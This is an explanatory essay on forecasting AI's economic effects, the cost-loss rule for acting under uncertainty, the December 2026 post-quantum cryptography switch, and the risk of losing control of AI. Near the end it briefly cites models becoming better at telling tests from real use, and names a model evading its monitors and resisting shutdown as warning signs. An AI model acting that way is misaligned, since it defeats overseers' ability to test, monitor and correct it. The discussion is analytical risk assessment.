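
The fit is worst for participation in 2050, where the weighted average is 57.6% and the stated forecast is 58.3%. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rule applies to one person's averages and these figures are medians across many people. A few extremely low outcomes pull an average down more than a median.

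The same reasoning can show how much of a claim depends on rapid AI progress. The economists also gave 10th and 90th percentiles. A smooth curve through their median answers implies roughly a 36% chance that participation will be below 60% at the start of 2030, and a 62% chance if progress is rapid. By the law of total probability, the chance $x$ in the other scenarios must satisfy

$$0.36 = 0.14 \times 0.62 + 0.86\,x$$

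so $x$ is about 32%. Rapid progress accounts for only about 9 of the 36 points. Participation could easily fall below 60% without it, and a forecaster who sees that happen shouldn't conclude that the rapid scenario has arrived.

Some people's answers contradicted each other. For example, someone might give a narrow range for growth overall, a 40% chance of rapid progress, and a very different growth rate if it happens. No outcomes in the remaining 60% of cases could make those answers consistent. For this reason, Karger and colleagues excluded 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% of those for 2050 from part of their analysis. For the general public, they excluded 38% and 41%.

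### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues then asked why the forecasts varied so much. People might disagree about how good AI will be, or agree about that but disagree about what it will do to the economy. The researchers separated these two kinds of disagreement with a *variance decomposition*, which divides the total spread of the forecasts into parts.

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's percentiles, once with no assumption about AI and once for rapid progress.
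2. From these and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what that person must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating the two as one scenario.
3. They pooled everyone's distributions.
4. They split the total variance into the part within scenarios and the part between them:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid s)] + \text{Var}(E[Y \mid s])$$

5. They divided each part again, into individual people's uncertainty and disagreement between people.

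For the economists, the result was:

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what the economy will do in any given scenario. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, which is almost entirely about the economic effects of AI rather than how fast AI will progress.

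Cunningham, an economist, had concluded the opposite from his comparison of published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." One of his good examples is a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the assumption about AI makes nearly all the difference. Growth reaches about 18% a year if AI can do every task within 20 years, roughly ten times what it would otherwise be.

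A calculation helps reconcile the two views. Suppose everyone agrees that rapid progress would add $d$ points to growth and disagrees only about how likely it is. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, this disagreement contributes $d^2\sigma_p^2$ to the variance. The economists expected rapid progress to add about one point, and their probabilities had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so the contribution is about 0.01. The total variance was 2.2, so the share is about 0.4%, close to the published 0.3%.

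If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 15 points to growth, the same disagreement would contribute a variance of 2.25, about equal to the total variance in their actual forecasts. So disagreement about AI progress matters little in the survey because the economists think even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. Cunningham would probably be right about people who expect it to change growth enormously.

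The method can produce either result. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6% and 8% if progress is rapid, and about 2% otherwise, so 89% of the variance lies between the scenarios. They also acknowledge a limitation that favours Cunningham's position. Two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different machines, for example if only one expects good robots, and the decomposition then counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The written answers suggest that this happened only to a limited extent, since most people who departed from the scenario did so in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots.

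### The case for explosive growth

Economists often call growth *explosive* when it reaches about 30% a year, some ten times the recent rate. The argument that AI could cause such growth starts from the difficulty of increasing the number of workers. A company can build more factories, but each new one adds less if there are too few people to work in it. If AI and robots could do all the work, companies could build workers as well as factories. If AI could also do research, the larger economy would fund more research, which would speed up growth further.

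Karger and colleagues cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI arrives that can broadly replace human labour. GATE, a model that Erdil and others built at Epoch AI, gives 30% growth by 2035 with its default settings. Erdil has said he doesn't expect growth that fast over the next ten years, partly because the model could be wrong.

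The most common objection is that some work will remain hard to automate and will hold back everything else. In the growth model Jones and Tonetti use to simulate the effects of AI, tasks are complements, meaning that more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery. Spending also shifts towards whatever remains scarce, so the sectors that AI improves can shrink as a share of the economy even as they produce more.

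The objection's strength depends on how much work remains unautomated. In a pessimistic case, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the same limit applies as in AI research: automating half of the tasks can at most double output, and automating 90% can at most multiply it by ten. A doubling over 20 years adds about 3.5% a year, while a tenfold rise adds about 12% a year over 20 years or 26% a year over ten. So very fast growth is possible despite bottlenecks, but AI would have to take over nearly all tasks quickly. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the machines and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, such as from accounting to nursing.

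Many of the surveyed economists probably had such bottlenecks in mind when they forecast 3.5%. But in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most physical as well as cognitive tasks, so there would be fewer bottlenecks. To defend a figure as low as 3.5% in that scenario, an economist has to rely mainly on slow adoption, regulation or political trouble lasting for 20 years after the technology exists. All of these are plausible. No rich country has grown at 30%, but that base rate is weak evidence here because machines that can do most jobs would also be unprecedented.

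Explosive growth before 2030 looks unlikely, because companies would have to build an enormous number of robots, power plants and data centres in three years. For the 2040s, neither side has much measured evidence.

### Evidence on jobs and productivity

The early data are mixed. Karger and colleagues review four studies of employment, the latest from February 2026:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Wages in those occupations rose, which could mean that firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.
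- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark. But firms that adopted AI did not show it more than firms that didn't.
- Davis, at the Dallas Fed, found that employment in exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages had not fallen.
- Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable.

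The Danish result bears most directly on whether AI caused the job losses. If it did, the losses should be largest in the firms that use AI. The study found no such losses, which suggests that something else, such as weaker demand after the pandemic, explains at least part of the fall. AI may still have contributed, because a firm might hire fewer graduates in expectation of tools that it hasn't bought yet. All four studies also predate most of 2026's models. The US economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November 2026, but one month's total can't show whether AI played a part.

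Productivity is easier to measure in a single workplace than in a country. In a study that Aghion and Bunel cite, workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three. US total factor productivity (TFP) growth averaged about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, and the economists in the survey expected 1.2% by 2030. For comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points. Some of AI's contribution may not appear in TFP, because statisticians attribute part of the extra output to the money spent on data centres.

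National figures are also too noisy to settle the dispute between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel soon. US TFP rose by 3.8% in 2022 and fell by 1.1% in 2023, and their estimates differ by only 0.61 points a year. Suppose that yearly growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To distinguish the two estimates with reasonable confidence, economists would need about

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 1.5}{0.61}\right)^2 \approx 24$$

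years of data, even if they knew exactly what growth would have been without AI. Explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two. In the meantime, it would be more useful to check the factors in Acemoglu's formula directly, by measuring how many tasks firms have automated and what they saved.

### Which parts are firm

Almost all economists agree that more capable AI tends to raise productivity. This prediction is firm because the gain can come from any of thousands of tasks. Predictions of the gain's size are much less firm, because they vary tenfold across reasonable values of two factors.

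Forecasts of jobs are weaker than forecasts of output because they depend on at least one more guess, about whether people who lose work to AI will find other work. Even in Korinek and Suh's model, where AI eventually does everything, everyone stays employed and wages fall by about 85% instead. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% unemployment in 2030, and only 6% if AI progress is rapid.

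The firmest part of any participation forecast is the downward pressure from ageing. If 70% of younger adults are in the labour force but only 20% of those over 65 are, each percentage-point rise in the over-65 share of adults lowers the overall rate by half a point. The number of older people is easy to predict, so this effect depends on little besides immigration and how late people retire.

The net result is less certain. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects participation to average 62.1% in 2046–2050, about the same as now, so it must expect other changes to offset ageing. The economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, which is about three points lower. That gap is about 70% as large as the effect Karger and colleagues attribute to AI, which is 4.2 points, or about ten million workers. They calculated this effect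 by subtracting the economists' 55.0% in the rapid scenario from their 59.2% in the slow one. Measured from the Budget Office's figure, the difference would be about seven points.

This uncertainty also affects the claim that AI will push labour force participation below 60% by 2030. The rate was 63.3% in February 2020, 62.6% in January 2025 and 61.8% in November 2026. Extending the trend since 2020 gives 61.1% at the start of 2030, and extending the faster trend since 2025 gives 60.4%. An ordinary recession could then push the rate below 60%, so a carelessly worded forecast could come true even if few people had lost their jobs to AI. A forecaster who wants to test AI's effect would do better to predict participation among people aged 25 to 54, where ageing makes little difference, and to compare occupations that use AI heavily with those that don't.

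## Deciding which predictions to act on

A government considering extra support for jobseekers can't wait until 2030 to learn whether labour force participation has fallen below 60%. It has to decide whether the chance is high enough to justify the cost.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply it to cases such as a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. Suppose that an event would cause a loss $L$, and that a precaution costing $C$ would prevent all of it. If the event has probability $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, while the precaution costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. The precaution is worth taking when

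$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. At 15%, it is still worth taking, even though it will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

Many precautions prevent only part of a loss. If a precaution prevents a fraction $e$ of the loss, the probability threshold rises to $C/(eL)$. For example, a precaution that costs 2% of the loss and prevents a quarter of it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 8%.

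People with different costs should act at different probabilities, so a percentage is more useful to them than "it will rain". Palmer and Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast for summer rain in Europe. For users with a very low or very high $C/L$, the yes-or-no forecast was worth no more than knowing how often it usually rains. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The value of a set of forecasts, averaged over all values of $C/L$ from 0 to 1, equals its *Brier skill score*, which compares its Brier score with that of always stating the base rate.

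Now suppose that a company would lose $10 million if some event happened, and that a fragile chain of guesses puts the probability anywhere from 5% to 40%. The average gain or loss from taking a precaution is:

| Cost of the precaution | $C/L$ | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 40% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2% | Gains $0.3m | Gains $3.8m | Act |
| $2 million | 20% | Loses $1.5m | Gains $2m | Depends on the guess |
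| $5 million | 50% | Loses $4.5m | Loses $1m | Don't act |

The estimate is equally fragile in every row, but this matters only for the $2 million precaution. Averaging doesn't settle that decision, because two reasonable ways of averaging give opposite answers. If every probability from 5% to 40% is equally likely, the average is 22.5% and the company should act. If every doubling is equally likely, so that 5–10% gets as much weight as 20–40%, the average is about 17% and it should not. It therefore makes sense to work out $C/L$ before spending much effort on estimating the probability.

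### When the estimate is too weak

A company in that position can look for a cheaper or more flexible action. A law firm that can't tell whether AI will reduce its need for lawyers could sign a two-year office lease instead of a ten-year one. The short lease may cost more per year, but it lets the firm change course sooner. Some steps are harder to reverse than they look, though. If every firm stops training graduates for three years, none of them can later hire the experienced lawyers those graduates would have become.

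The firm can also choose actions that are useful under several outcomes. Teaching junior lawyers to check AI's drafts helps whether AI replaces some of them or only lets them take on more cases.

Information is worth buying if it could change the decision. Suppose the company considering the $2 million precaution knows that the true chance is either 5% or 40%, each equally likely, and a study would reveal which. Without the study, it takes the precaution and pays $2 million. With the study, it skips the precaution in the half of cases where the chance is 5%, and its average loss in those cases is $0.5 million. Its overall average cost falls to $1.25 million, so the study is worth up to $750,000. For the $200,000 precaution, the same study is worth nothing, because the company would act whatever the result. McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by how much uncertainty their answers should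 remove, but a decision-maker might rank them quite differently.

An organization can also commit in advance to act when a named measurement reaches a stated level. The law firm could decide to hire a fifth fewer graduates if its partners accept 80% of AI drafts without real changes for two quarters in a row. Some AI companies have safety rules of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, describes rules that trigger specific safety measures when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when nobody has good evidence, because a developer waiting for signs of danger would release the model, while one that had to demonstrate safety would not.

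Developers need to start work on a safeguard early enough to finish before it is needed. If a safeguard takes six months to install and task time horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons will more than triple during the installation. A developer should therefore start when horizons are less than a third of the length it considers dangerous.

A test could also miss a dangerous ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. And a company has reasons to interpret its own results favorably. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold is a good argument for letting outsiders see the data.

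### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

In December 2026, governments and companies had to act on a danger they could describe only vaguely. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, though nobody has built one. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published standards for it.

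On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch at once, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the official guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

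Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the next day. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

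On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the findings didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now intend to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

None of them named the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some early reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that a common kind of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA, another common method, might still do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a confidential briefing, advised people to assume that both were affected. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government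 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too told businesses to switch quickly.

People who disagreed about the danger could agree on the action because it didn't require a long forecast. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose that an organisation needs $m$ years to switch, that its data must stay secret for $s$ years, and that attackers will be able to read the old encryption in $b$ years. Data sent just before the switch is exposed if

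$$m + s > b$$

A hospital that needs four years to switch to new encryption and must protect its records for 20 years is safe only if the old encryption holds for 24 years. To justify switching, its managers need only recognize that they can't rule out a break within that time, not predict when it will happen.

A quantum computer, an AI model or a human mathematician might break the old encryption. Switching to the new standards protects against all three, as long as those standards remain secure.

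The precaution was also cheaper than it looked. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order had already told US agencies to finish switching by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. For an organisation that must switch anyway, $C$ is only the extra cost of doing it sooner. If hurrying costs $1 million and exposure would cost $100 million, a 1% chance of exposure is enough to justify hurrying. This assumes that switching prevents the whole loss, but it can't protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA also warned that organisations buying equipment without the new protection may have to replace it, so delay could also cost money.

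The biggest doubt is about the replacement. Some of the new standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some lattice problems. The company saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), Whitehouse recommends *cryptographic agility*, which usually means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything else. Such agility is useful whichever algorithm fails, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers it a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

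Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't check the discoveries. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, though the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner. But there were already good reasons to switch before December, and they would still hold if the new weaknesses turned out to be minor. The case for finishing by mid-2027 rather than 2030 depends more on those weaknesses. It also depends on costs, and an AI company can probably change its own software more easily than a hospital can replace old equipment.

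### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Few other AI risks have a tested remedy that people were going to adopt anyway, so policymakers usually have to choose between acting before they have good evidence and waiting for it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the *evidence dilemma*. Early measures may prove useless or harmful, but waiting could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in ability, or even make it too late to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same description of the choice.

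The argument for acting early is that evidence of harm usually appears after the technology does, and a law or a safety method may then take years to develop. If the warning comes one year before the harm and the response takes three, waiting for proof means responding two years too late. Forecasts have also often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Anyone who had trusted AI researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, and had planned to prepare in the 2040s, would have had no time to prepare.

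But early action has costs. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can entrench measures that don't work, and that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing its benefits there. False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the cost-loss model a probability $q$ that people act on a warning, so that the expected cost after a warning is

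$$qC + (1-q)pL$$

If $q$ never changes, this is smaller than $pL$ exactly when $p$ exceeds $C/L$, so the threshold stays the same. If each false alarm lowers $q$, it also makes future warnings less useful. $C$ does not include this effect, which is a reason to warn less often.

A more basic objection is that the cost-loss test can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is the death of all eight billion people, a precaution as harmful as 8,000 deaths passes the test at a probability of one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for an event that has never happened. The test can also support opposite policies. A tiny chance that AI will kill everyone would justify stopping its development, and a tiny chance that it will prevent a deadly pandemic would justify speeding it up.

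This objection is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities from long chains. It is much weaker against someone who can defend a risk estimate of 5%, because 5% is not tiny. That person still has to show that the precaution would work, which also depends on a chain of steps that should be examined just as carefully. An international halt on AI development, for example, would prevent a catastrophe only if governments agreed to it, detected cheating and kept it going until somebody made the technology safe.

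The dilemma is hardest for measures that are both expensive and difficult to undo. A government can require AI companies to report serious incidents, then repeal the rule if the reports prove useless. It can't so easily rebuild an industry it has closed, or take back a model a company has published for anyone to download.

### Six current claims

The table applies the tests to six claims as they stood in December 2026. Its entries are judgements, and people who count links differently would change some of them.

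| Claim | Horizon | Depth | Record | Routes | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores higher on checkable tasks in 2027 | 1 year | 1–2 | Direction right, size often wrong | Many developers and methods | Plan on it |
| AI finds more serious security flaws in 2027 | 1 year | 1 | Short, but it is already happening | Many models and many targets | Repair and replace systems now |
| Data centres use a larger share of US electricity in 2030 | 4 years | 1–2 | Poor in 1999; better data now | Many builders, but all rely on AI spending | Expand the grid in stages |
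| AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | 1 year | About 4 | About a year of data, mostly from one company | Several companies, with similar methods | Get outside measurements and agree triggers |
| AI pushes US participation below 60% by 2030 | 3 years | About 4 | No month below 60% since the 1970s | Ageing or a recession could do it without AI | Support workers whatever the cause |
| People lose control of AI | Unknown | 6 or more | None | Many, but with disputed shared premises | Cheap safeguards now, triggers for costly ones |

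**Checkable tasks.** A company choosing software for 2028 should assume that models will be better at coding than they are today, but it shouldn't adopt a plan that works only if they reach a particular score. The prediction would be undermined if no developer set a new record for six months, or if development halted generally.

**Security flaws.** In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another worked on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected deployed systems, but the weaknesses that the companies confirmed in December do affect them. AI is also finding flaws in ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

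The claim has a depth of one only because it stops at finding flaws. Great damage would also require attackers to get similar models, reach unpatched systems, and defeat any other defences. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell security products, and Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Installing updates quickly takes little enough effort to be worthwhile in either case. The claim would weaken if repeated AI searches of the same software found fewer and fewer serious flaws.

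The rise in data centres' share of electricity is more certain than its size. Power companies can therefore add capacity in stages and ask developers to commit money first, so that households don't pay for power lines that nobody uses. Falling chip orders or abandoned building sites would be much stronger reasons to lower the forecast than a cancelled announcement.

**AI researchers.** This claim is about next year, so it makes little sense to wait for proof. But the evidence, mainly METR's measurements at Anthropic, is too thin to justify drastic steps on its own. Governments could ask for similar measurements at other companies and agree now on how to respond to a bad result. The claim would become much firmer if a second company showed the same acceleration, or if models working alone invented training methods as good as people's. It would weaken if the speed-up at Anthropic turned out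 to be near the bottom of METR's range.

Most of the chance that participation falls below 60% comes from scenarios without rapid AI progress. A government could extend unemployment benefits automatically whenever employment among people aged 25 to 54 falls by a set amount. This would also help in a recession, and would cost little if employment didn't fall. A large retraining programme is harder to justify. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results from studies of retraining, so nobody knows how much of the loss it would prevent. If job losses were concentrated in firms that use AI, AI would be a more likely cause.

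Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They also found that researchers couldn't reliably say what level of ability should trigger mandatory measures.

With low and high inputs, Carlsmith's estimate for his version of this risk ranges from about 1% to 40%. A precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth taking across that whole range if it costs less than 0.1% of the loss, and at no point in it if it costs more than 4%. The loss is so large that tighter security, monitoring of AI agents and rehearsed shutdowns would probably cost less than 0.1% of it, and they would also help against ordinary accidents and theft. The cost of a long worldwide halt could fall between the two figures or outside them, depending on what people would give up and whether the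 halt would hold.

A deployed model that evaded its monitors for weeks and resisted shutdown would be strong evidence of greater risk. A method that reliably exposed hidden goals, including ones researchers had planted as a test, would be a good reason to lower the risk estimate.
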